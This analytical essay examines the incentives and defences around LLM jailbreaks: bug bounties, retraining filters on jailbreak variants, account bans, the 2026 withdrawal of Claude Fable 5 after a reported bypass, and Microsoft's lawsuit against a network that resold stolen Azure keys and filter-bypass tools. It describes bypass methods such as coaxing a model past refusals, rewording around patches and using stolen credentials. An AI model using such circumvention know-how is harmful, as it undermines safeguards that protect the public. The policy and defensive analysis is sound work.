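Perez and Sharma also mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate designs, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty measures what its participants can do for the money on offer, which may be less than a determined specialist can do.

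The closest match to the earlier 95.6% block rate comes from about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers had tried to get weapons information. The probe alone missed about 1.4%, and combining it with a separate filter missed even less. The attacks were old, and nobody had designed them to beat a probe.

Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Perez and Sharma tested two jailbreaks on a multiple-choice science exam where Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%. It scored 49% with one jailbreak and 32% with the other, while guessing would score 25%. For someone who needs reliable technical help, this lowers b, the benefit of the offence, even when the jailbreak succeeds. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

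Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the new design that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

### Selling a jailbreak or posting it

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it, post it, sell it to criminals or keep it. Bounties are meant to give finders a reason to report a flaw instead of exploiting it, as Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) explained. Drivers have no comparable incentive, since police don't pay them for finding a way around a checkpoint.

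Suppose a finder thinks a report has a 50% chance of winning $20,000, because someone else may have reported first or the judges may decide that the jailbreak isn't universal. Reporting is then worth $10,000 on average, and few people would value a forum's admiration for posting the jailbreak that highly. But a jailbreak that gets answers to only three of eight questions might have a 5% chance of earning $1,000. Reporting it would be worth $50 on average, and a finder could easily prefer the admiration.

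This is one reason to pay for partial jailbreaks. Anthropic's first bounty set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, which disappointed Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, because a partial one would also reveal a worrying gap. The payments still rose with the number of questions answered, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total although no one reached the goal. In later campaigns, however, it raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut those for narrower ones. That directs effort towards the most dangerous attacks but gives people who find lesser ones more reason to post them.

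A better filter also makes a bounty less attractive. The top reward for breaking the successor was $35,000, and 1,736 hours of work produced one high-risk vulnerability. Even if that find had earned the full reward, the participants would have averaged about $20 an hour. If the next filter takes ten times as long to break, the reward would have to be $350,000 to match that rate. Otherwise skilled people may stop looking, and the operator could wrongly conclude from the lack of reports that the filter is secure.

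A bounty has little influence on people who want the forbidden answers for themselves, because reporting a jailbreak would get it patched. But they can still lose the jailbreak if someone else reports it.

### What the companies pay and what they keep confidential

Anthropic's maximum reward for a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 for a test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then to $35,000. In 2026, the company opened a separate programme on HackerOne for jailbreaks that get hacking help from its model Claude Fable 5.

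OpenAI's programme for biological risks has grown in a similar way. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. In July 2026 OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000, according to its announcement. Applicants need approval and must sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI also runs a public bounty for other kinds of misuse and safety problems.

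Companies can pay more for conventional software flaws than for jailbreaks. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports a maximum payout for these flaws of more than three times the reward for a biological jailbreak. The security company Gray Swan is also running a contest with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

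OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* applies its confidentiality terms to all prompts, replies, findings and communications. A participant who thought that OpenAI had wrongly rejected a report, or had taken too long to fix a serious flaw, couldn't publish the evidence or warn another company whose model had the same weakness. The public would then depend on OpenAI to say how well its safeguards had worked.

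Some secrecy makes sense because strangers can copy a published jailbreak within minutes, while a patch may take days. With biological weapons, a few successful copies could do great harm. Software security researchers often agree not to publish a flaw until it is fixed. That works less well for jailbreaks, because a published method can help people find variants that the patch misses, or can work on another company's model.

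But this is a reason to keep methods secret, not results. Anthropic published the number of participants, hours and successful attempts in its public challenge, and disclosed that its own filter had failed. It could have done so without describing any attack. A confidentiality agreement could leave participants free to disclose how many flaws they reported, how serious the flaws were and how long the company took to fix them.

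Secrecy also affects how companies rate a jailbreak. Anthropic's draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks adds up scores for how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. On the last measure, a public method gets the top score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The zero makes sense if only the reporter knows the method, but it is misleading if someone else could find the method in an afternoon. The draft does let assessors raise the final rating.

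### Retraining on a few examples

A report is useful only if the developer can act on it. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested how much a filter could learn from a single jailbreak. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six published types of attack. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants per type, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers retrained an input filter on these variants and harmless requests, and adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same.

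New attacks of the same types then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Modified versions, which stood in for attackers' attempts to get around the patch, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. The filter let through an average of 12% of attacks when it learned from only the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it had the full set of variants. OpenAI's November 2023 patch, which light rewording largely defeated, may not have covered such a wide range of variants.

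The models in the experiment are old, and the researchers wrote the modified attacks themselves. They acknowledge that people who knew how the retraining worked might design attacks to exploit it. JailbreaksOverTime, a more recent study of timestamped jailbreaks from the web, also found that regular retraining helped, but much less against entirely new kinds of attack.

Whether retraining can outpace sharing depends on how long each jailbreak lasts and how long the community takes to replace it. If a jailbreak works for L days before it is patched, and finding the next one takes T days, the community has a working jailbreak L/(L + T) of the time. With a one-day patch and a nine-day search, it has one 10% of the time. If the patch takes 150 days, as it could in 2023, and the search still takes nine, the share rises to 94%.

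Even 10% might be too much. If a harmful project needs 14 days of working access, a patient user could collect them one at a time over 131 days, and one day of access is enough for a project that needs only a few answers. Peng and colleagues likewise say that a fast response works best when each failure does little harm and serious damage takes sustained use.

L also includes the time before the developer notices. Peng and colleagues assumed that a slower check, run after the reply was sent, would identify successful jailbreaks. A jailbreak that also got past this check would never enter the training data unless someone reported it. Bounties help most with jailbreaks like this, especially if honest finders use the same methods as dangerous ones.

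T can fall to zero if members search for the next jailbreak while the current one still works and keep a few in reserve. Retraining on variants of the public jailbreak weakens this strategy if the reserve jailbreaks resemble it, but quite different ones survive the patch. A developer can't tell from its patching speed alone whether the reserve jailbreaks are similar enough for retraining to block them.

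Fast updates can introduce new mistakes. During Anthropic's first bounty, one report looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 word fragments of a reply reach the user after the filter had correctly flagged it. A developer that retrains every day has to test the whole system each time.

### Suspending accounts and checking identities

Suspending accounts can greatly slow a long search for a jailbreak. It took 198,000 attempts to find the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's successor system, and an ordinary user who made thousands of blocked attempts would attract attention. In an example invented by Clymer and colleagues, one blocked attempt in 50 leads to a ban, and a new account takes five hours to obtain. At those rates, if nearly all 198,000 attempts were blocked, the search would use up almost 4,000 accounts. Replacing them would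 take about 19,800 hours, more than 11 times as long as the testing itself.

Bans would be less effective against a large community, whose members already have accounts. If the forum with 229,000 members shared the work, fewer than 2% of them would lose an account. The developer would have to link accounts that try the same things, for example by looking for near-identical prompts, and treat their attempts as one search.

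Bans can also hit innocent people. Suppose a developer suspends anyone with five flagged requests in their last 1,000. If the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of requests at random, only about one ordinary user in 5,800 would be suspended. But Sharma and colleagues found that their filters made more mistakes on questions about chemistry. A chemist whose requests were ten times as likely to set off the filter would have a 56% chance of suspension.

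A person could review each case before any suspension. Delayed review hides which request led to detection, and it can use slower, more accurate checks than a filter that runs during a live reply. Delay is reasonable while a user is still probing the filter without success, but dangerous once they have got past it.

Verified access would let the chemist prove who they are and use a less restrictive filter. Anthropic says it expects to block much legitimate security work on Fable 5, such as authorised attempts to break into a client's network, until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users. With approved accounts, these users would have less reason to look for jailbreaks, and the developer could set a stricter filter for everyone else. The approved accounts would be worth stealing or renting out, so the developer would need to keep monitoring them.

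Anthropic already requires researchers in its security bounty to register with a HackerOne email address, which helps the company distinguish paid testers from attackers. Researchers who test the ordinary product without joining a programme don't have this protection and could lose their accounts.

It is unclear how well these measures work in practice. Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring among Fable 5's safeguards but gives no figures on their effect, and public evidence that bans reduce repeated probing is lacking. Counting banned accounts wouldn't settle the question, since the same people may return under new names. A developer could learn more by suspending a random half of borderline accounts immediately and the rest a month later, then comparing how often prompts like each group's reappeared anywhere on its service.

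## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

A developer that catches someone getting past its filters usually suspends the account or patches the filter. But in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US government order prompted by a reported jailbreak led the company to disable the model for everyone. It stayed offline for 19 days. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and whether a single narrow jailbreak should be enough to take a model off the market.

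### The launch and its filters

On 9 June Anthropic released the same model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release, so it relied heavily on Fable 5's safeguards to keep the public from using them.

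When Fable 5's filters flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the system notifies the user. The filters cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a competing model on Fable 5's answers. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. They were deliberately broad and sent most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8.

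Rerouting gives harmless users less reason to look for a jailbreak than a refusal does. In the deterrence condition, b is the benefit of the offence. If the chatbot refuses, b is the full value of the answer, but if Opus 4.8 replies, b is the difference in value between its answer and Fable 5's. That difference may be close to zero for a student with a chemistry question, but it could still be large for a criminal who needs the stronger model's hacking skills.

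Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside partner sent the model harmful hacking requests, some combined with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Shared jailbreak prompts had worked far better in 2023, but the partner tested only single messages. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief initial testing.

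Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on the new models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to look for jailbreaks spread over many requests. Average-speed cameras similarly record every driver to catch the few who speed.

### Pliny's announcement

Within two days of the launch, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny published screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what were supposedly the model's hidden instructions.

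Anthropic replied that Pliny had not broken its main safeguards. It said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but that the filters are separate programs and were still running. Anthropic also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous material past the filters.

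Part of this dispute is about the word "jailbreak". Training a model to refuse is a safeguard, so talking it out of a refusal is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. Anthropic used a narrower definition, in which the method also has to get past the filters and provide real help with something dangerous. Pliny's method may have been a jailbreak only in the ordinary sense.

Rerouting also makes screenshots harder to interpret. If Fable 5's filters flag a request and Opus 4.8 answers it, the person who sent it could easily believe they had jailbroken Fable 5. Only Anthropic can check the logs to see which model replied.

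Others besides Pliny also got past some of the safeguards. 0DIN (2026), a security group that tests models against catalogues of known attacks, counted 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the Fable 5 tests short, so 11 is a minimum. Even so, the large drop suggests that the new safeguards stopped many methods that had worked on earlier models.

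### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The directive required the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

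Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed online.

The administration and Anthropic both trace the order to a different demonstration from the posts by Pliny that 0DIN blamed. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the administration's account on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks attributed the jailbreak to a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government that had been testing Fable 5. The news site Semafor identified the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers.

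The two demonstrations suggest different lessons. The government received the report from a company that does business with Anthropic, and the order did not depend on the public seeing it. If a public post had caused the ban, jailbreakers could conclude that publicity gets a model banned.

A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the order was made partly because the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the Fable 5 jailbreak. If the suspicion played a part, the order is a poor guide to how the government would treat a similar jailbreak that came without such a suspicion.

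### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Sacks said the partner and the government thought this was serious because the bypass gave the public access to what Anthropic itself had treated as a cyberweapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that it issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused.

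In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It did not directly address whether Amodei had refused to act. The two accounts are compatible if Amodei declined to withdraw the model because the bypass seemed trivial.

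Anthropic later tested its claim about other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Eight models could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models.

Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs Luta Security, read the report and also took Anthropic's side. Moussouris told The Atlantic that the report showed "the model working as intended" for defensive work (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had given Moussouris the report and asked for an opinion, but did not pay for one.

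This is good evidence that the demonstration itself did little harm. The bypass could still be harmful, because a method that works on an easy flaw might also work on a hard one.

To find out, someone would have to collect flaws that Mythos 5 can exploit and Opus 4.8 can't, then test whether Fable 5 can exploit them when the bypass is used. If Fable 5 failed, Anthropic would be right that the method gave attackers nothing new. If it succeeded even a few times, Sacks's concern would be justified, however minor the flaws in the original report. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but the evidence in its post covers only the flaws that Amazon reported, not harder ones.

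### One narrow jailbreak or a universal one

Anthropic argued that if regulators recalled a model whenever someone found a narrow jailbreak, no company could release a new model. The arithmetic supports this. If one user in ten million found a narrow jailbreak each month, a model with 300 million users would have 30 new ones every month. A rule that allowed none would keep the model permanently offline, whereas police keep a road open even after one driver finds a way around a checkpoint.

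It is less clear what standard the administration wanted. Willison quoted an Axios report that one option was to make sure Anthropic's models couldn't be jailbroken, though this might be impossible. A source familiar with the administration's thinking also told Axios that the solution might simply be for Anthropic to change its attitude, so that nobody felt dismissed. A company can change its attitude, but that doesn't give other developers a standard to follow.

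Anthropic's standard distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. The company's filters block some requests that are almost certainly harmless, to leave a safety margin around the harmful ones. A "minor" jailbreak gets answers only to requests within this margin or, sometimes, to ambiguous ones. A "narrow harmful" jailbreak gets the model to do one specific dangerous thing, while a universal one gets it to do a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

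The margin works like a 50 mph limit on a road that is safe at 60. A driver doing 55 has broken the limit but isn't in much danger. A weakness of the scheme is that Anthropic decides how wide the margin is and which jailbreaks fall inside it, whereas the police don't decide which speeds are safe. Fable 5's margin was much wider than any earlier model's, so more bypasses could count as minor.

A standard that counts only universal jailbreaks also has problems. Someone who wants to break into one hospital's computers needs only a narrow jailbreak that works for that task. People can also combine narrow jailbreaks. If each one worked on a tenth of dangerous tasks and they overlapped only by chance, the 11 that 0DIN found would together cover about 69% of the tasks, though those 11 may have been much weaker than this. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty likewise achieved more as a group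 than any of them did alone.

Callahan (2026), in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and that OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, classes all the models in that family as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and calls their safeguards the company's most robust yet. If Callahan is right, GPT-5.6 was released in July despite universal jailbreaks, even though a narrow one had led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June. The cases may differ, though, because developers often patch what testers find before a release, so a jailbreak found in testing might no longer work once the model is public.

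A better standard would measure how much harm a jailbreak makes possible that people couldn't do without it, and how many people could use it before the developer patches it. Anthropic's draft severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, uses similar criteria. The scale would have shown the two sides in the June dispute which test to run, but it might not have settled the dispute, because they disagreed about its first item, how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do.

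Measuring harm against what other models can already do also has a drawback. If GPT-5.5 is too helpful to hackers, that doesn't make it safe for Fable 5 to be equally helpful. Every developer could defend its model by citing the others, and the accepted level of risk would rise with each release. A government could prevent this by judging the models together, but the June order applied to only one company.

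### The return and the cost of the new filter

The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to look for security flaws in its own models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and 100 attempts at the same thing ought to stand out in its records.

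The figure also applies only to that technique, and light rewording might get around the new filter, as it got around OpenAI's patch of November 2023. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Their judgement covers more than one technique, but it was reported by Anthropic, whose own safeguards they were testing.

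The new filter flags ordinary users' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead. The Decoder notes that users had already complained before the suspension that Fable 5 was too restrictive. At the launch, Anthropic had admitted to Fortune (2026) that the filters would block some harmless requests at first, and said it was working to improve them. The government's order led the company to flag more of them instead.

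Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. If people started ten million Fable 5 sessions a day, each additional percentage point that the filter rerouted would affect another 100,000 sessions daily. Most of those users would lose only a little quality, but programmers chose Fable 5 because it was better at difficult coding, and the new filter makes more mistakes on that kind of work.

The benefit is less clear. When the new filter catches the technique, it passes the request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. An attacker who wanted what Amazon's researchers got can still get it from Opus 4.8 or another company's model. This is direct displacement, since Anthropic's own system moves the request. The filter improves security only if the bypass would also have worked on harder flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find, and Anthropic's tests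 didn't establish whether it would.

The change could also hurt defenders. Willison quoted the argument that a developer can't remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking the fixes. Open-source maintainers need help with those tasks every day. Trusted access to Mythos 5 solves the problem for large organisations, but weekend volunteers are unlikely to qualify.

Anthropic could estimate how many more harmless requests the new filter blocks by running the old and new filters on the same traffic and having people review a sample of the requests that only the new one blocks. The 30 days of stored data would make this fairly easy. If nearly all of the sampled requests were harmless, Anthropic and the government would have to decide whether stopping one technique justified blocking such requests.

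### The jailbreak that Pliny kept back

On 24 July Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but decided not to publish it, citing "model bans" as one reason. Pliny is known for publishing jailbreaks and had announced a bypass of Fable 5 almost immediately in June, so this decision was a notable change.

It suggests that the consequences of sharing can influence what a community shares. This differs from ordinary deterrence because the June order took the model away from all its users, including the jailbreakers, rather than punishing Amazon's researchers or Pliny. The equivalent on the road would be drivers who stopped posting checkpoint locations because they feared that the police would close the road.

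The usual condition still applies if we reinterpret its terms. Let b be the admiration a jailbreaker gets from a post, p the chance that the post leads to a ban, and F how much losing the model would hurt that person. Someone who uses the model every day has a large F and may decide not to post. A criminal who wants one set of instructions has a small F, because it matters little to them if the model disappears a week later. The threat of a ban therefore deters people who enjoy using the model more than people with a single harmful aim.

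It also depends on what people believe about p. The June order followed a private report by a large company, so a public post might be less likely to cause a ban than jailbreakers think. 0DIN had told its readers that Pliny's posts caused the June order. A belief like this can keep people quiet whether or not it is correct.

Withholding a jailbreak isn't always safer than publishing it. Withholding stops thousands of strangers from copying the method, which is a clear gain if the method is universal. But a developer can't patch a jailbreak it doesn't know about, as with the prompts that Discord groups kept to themselves. For the public, the best outcome is a private report and a quick patch. A fear of bans could discourage private reports too, because a finder who saw what followed Amazon's report may hesitate to tell anyone.

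The evidence for a change in norms is one decision by one person. Pliny also had other reasons, and nobody can check an unpublished jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, Pliny's June claims had also turned out less impressive than they first looked. To show that the ban changed how the community behaves, researchers would have to count the new jailbreaks people posted before and after 12 June, and compare Fable 5 with models that no government had threatened.

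### The release pause of November 2026

By December, Anthropic was selling a later version, Claude Fable 5.2. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the pause will last until Anthropic has better systems for flagging harmful use. Models already on the market remain available.

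The announcement also included a separate delay in training, which, unlike the release pause, doesn't depend on the filters. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical staff away from the teams that make the models more capable. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

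In June Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model, and in November it held back new models because its filters weren't good enough. These positions are consistent. A recall interrupts the work of people who already depend on a model, while holding back an unreleased one doesn't. A more capable model also needs a better filter. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, and the next model makes each one that gets through ten times as harmful, the filter would have to stop 99.9% to keep the expected harm the same.

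Unlike a patch, a pause also stops people from sharing jailbreaks that work on the model, because they can't use it. But it does nothing about Fable 5.2, and competitors may release models of similar ability in the meantime. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the pause lasts longer than that, some of the people Anthropic is worried about could turn to another company's model.

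Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, less than two weeks after the company went public. Nolan also notes that the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates. Anthropic could answer them by publishing the test that the filters have to pass before the pause ends. Otherwise outsiders won't know whether it resumed releases because the filters had improved or because a competitor had caught up.

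### Reports that went unanswered

Better filters also depend on what a company does with the jailbreaks reported to it. In July, a security researcher and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described seven jailbreaks that worked on various language models, including two that worked on Claude. The researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market debut in November, the researcher tried one again, and the same prompts still worked. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, says that Anthropic did not reply to the researcher's reports about this.

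This is one person's account, and "resolved" could mean several things. Anthropic may have patched the jailbreak, then accidentally undone the patch when it updated the model. Or it may have closed the report because it thought the answers did little harm. Some answers were about petrol bombs and illegal drugs, which the filters for weapons of mass destruction aren't mainly designed to catch. Others were about enriching uranium for weapons, which is much closer to what those filters should stop.

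If the account is right, a reported jailbreak worked for about four months. Anthropic had produced a filter for Amazon's technique in 18 days, while its best model was off the market. Giving Amazon's technique priority was reasonable if the July jailbreak really was minor, but the researcher couldn't have known it was minor without a reply. In June Anthropic had promised that a team would monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

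Silence can also discourage finders from reporting flaws privately. Some may do so only because they expect the company to fix the flaw. If the company marks a report resolved and the prompt still works, the finder has a good reason to publish the next one. Anthropic could avoid much of this by saving the prompts from every closed report and rerunning them whenever it changes a model or a filter. These tests would catch the easiest failures to detect, such as a prompt that worked in July and still works word for word in November.

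## Microsoft's lawsuit against a network that sold filter bypasses

When someone posts a jailbreak, the developer can patch it and ban the accounts that use it. In December 2024 Microsoft also sued ten unidentified people, alleging that they had supplied or used a service that gave outsiders access to its image generator and showed them how to get past the filters. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Bans on radar detectors and limits on checkpoint-warning apps also target the supply of tools for evading enforcement, but those products are sold openly, while this group allegedly depended on stolen credentials.

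Nearly everything publicly known about the group comes from Microsoft, which is both the accuser and the company whose filters failed. Its account of what the members did is a set of allegations.

### Stolen keys and resold access

The Azure OpenAI Service lets businesses run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. A customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a string of 52 letters and numbers that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can use the service at the customer's expense. Microsoft says that in July 2024 its incident team found someone using a stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

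Some customers had left their keys exposed on public websites, but the company doesn't know exactly how the group obtained all the keys, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). The group's software let people request images through a simple form, without writing code or having an account of their own. It also showed when a filter had rejected a request, which helped the group learn what the filters missed. Microsoft alleges that members made thousands of harmful images.

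Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network's members into three groups. Creators built the tools. Providers adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price. Users made the images. Some resellers also gave buyers detailed instructions for producing forbidden content.

Banning accounts is one of the better defences against jailbreaking because replacing them takes time. Stolen keys weaken this defence, since someone who buys access from a reseller with a stock of them saves most of that time. The ban also affects the customer who owns the account, who may not know that anyone else is using it.

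### Seizing the website and naming defendants

Microsoft first replaced the affected customers' keys and strengthened its filters. It filed the lawsuit on 19 December, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. A federal judge in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website that the company considered essential to the operation. TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content* reports that a code repository also went offline.

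The seizure was also meant to help investigators identify the people behind the service and learn how they made money, Microsoft's lawyer Steven Masada wrote when the court unsealed the case in January 2025 (Masada, in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*).

In February Microsoft filed an amended complaint that named four alleged suppliers, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It also said it was preparing to refer people to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere. It withheld the identities of two people in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

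Members quickly began speculating in their online channels about who the unnamed defendants were and what might happen to them. Some posted personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Other members, or apparent members, emailed the lawyers to blame someone else. Microsoft says these tips helped it name defendants, and that the amended complaint produced more chatter and evidence.

Microsoft presents the reaction as a sign of powerful deterrence. The reaction suggests that some members became more worried about being caught, and mistrust makes it harder to run a business that depends on sharing keys and tools. But a frightened member might leave or just switch to a new alias and a more private channel. Microsoft also chose which messages to publish. An anonymous tip could come from a competitor trying to shut down a rival.

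One email described a relay service with more than 3,500 users. Nobody has confirmed that number, but it shows why Microsoft might concentrate on suppliers. The amended complaint covers seven alleged users, or 0.2% of 3,500. If each user had a 0.2% chance of being sued and losing $10,000, the expected penalty per user would be $20. Closing the relay would affect all 3,500, though only until they found another.

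### Did the disruption last?

The amended complaint contains the best evidence that one of the measures worked. Microsoft alleges that the group used the stolen Azure credentials from at least July to September 2024, and would have continued if the company had not cancelled and replaced them. This fix therefore seems to have ended this use of the service about three months before the lawsuit, which targeted the people and their website.

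The fix may not have been permanent. In the same document, Microsoft argued that the defendants would probably resume if they obtained more stolen credentials, and that parts of the scheme continued until at least January 2025. A plaintiff seeking an injunction has an incentive to describe the threat as ongoing, but the risk is plausible because companies keep leaking keys.

Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline of its legal actions with entries up to June 2026, credits the operation with cutting off the group's revenue and limiting its ability to misuse AI. It gives no figures for either effect and mentions no arrest, conviction or court judgment in the case. Some of its other entries are more specific:

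| Target | Action | Later result in Microsoft's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Seized domains in an operation dated December 2024 | No arrest, judgment or measured reduction |
| Sellers of "Fake ONNX" phishing kits | Seized 240 domains in November 2024 | An Egyptian court sentenced members to two to three years in prison in February 2026 |
| Sellers of RaccoonO365 phishing kits | Seized 338 domains in September 2025 | Arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 |
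| Storm-1152, which sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts | Seized its infrastructure | Fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% |

The Egyptian sentences came 15 months after the seizure, so a lack of early arrests in the Storm-2139 case would not have meant much. By June 2026, though, 18 months had passed. Criminal investigations can take longer than that, and the authorities could be conducting one in secret.

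Storm-1152 is probably the closest comparison because it also sold a way around Microsoft's checks on who can use its services. A result like the 60% reduction would show real disruption. But Microsoft needed a second injunction in July 2024 after the defendants violated the first, according to Cahill (2024), the law firm that represented it. Microsoft describes disruption work as "often continuous, not one-and-done". It later sought a default judgment, which a court can grant when defendants don't respond (the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction*). Such a judgment can support further seizures, but it doesn't put anyone in prison, and collecting damages abroad may be impossible.

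Microsoft could show whether the operation against Storm-2139 had a lasting effect by publishing the number of stolen keys it found each month before and after the seizure. Resellers' prices would also help, since they should have risen if the operation made access scarcer. If prices stayed the same and new sellers appeared within weeks, the lawsuit probably did little beyond inconveniencing the people it named.

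Microsoft could also reduce the supply of usable keys. It advises customers to move important systems to a sign-in method that ties access to an identity and a role, but keys remain the default for most Azure services. A safer default would help customers who never read the advice. Microsoft could also check with any customer that suddenly requested hundreds of pictures after never having used the image generator.

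### Why stolen access is easier to sue over

The amended complaint makes seven legal claims. It describes six suppliers and seven users, but Microsoft dropped its claims against one supplier to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. The table counts the remaining five suppliers and the seven users.

| Claim | Conduct that Microsoft alleges | Suppliers accused | Users accused |
|---|---|---|---|
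| Computer fraud | Using its computers without permission | 4 | 7 |
| Circumvention | Getting past technical controls on its software | 4 | 7 |
| Trafficking in circumvention tools | Supplying technology designed for that purpose | 5 | 0 |
| False designation of origin | Making or distributing harmful images that carry Microsoft's name in hidden data | 4 | 4 |
| Racketeering | Taking part in an organised criminal enterprise | 5 | 4 |
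| Trespass | Interfering with its computers | 4 | 7 |
| Interference with contracts | Using up services that its customers had paid for | 4 | 7 |

Three of the seven users do not appear to have made any forbidden images. Microsoft sued them only for access, so it could win those claims without proving anything about jailbreaks.

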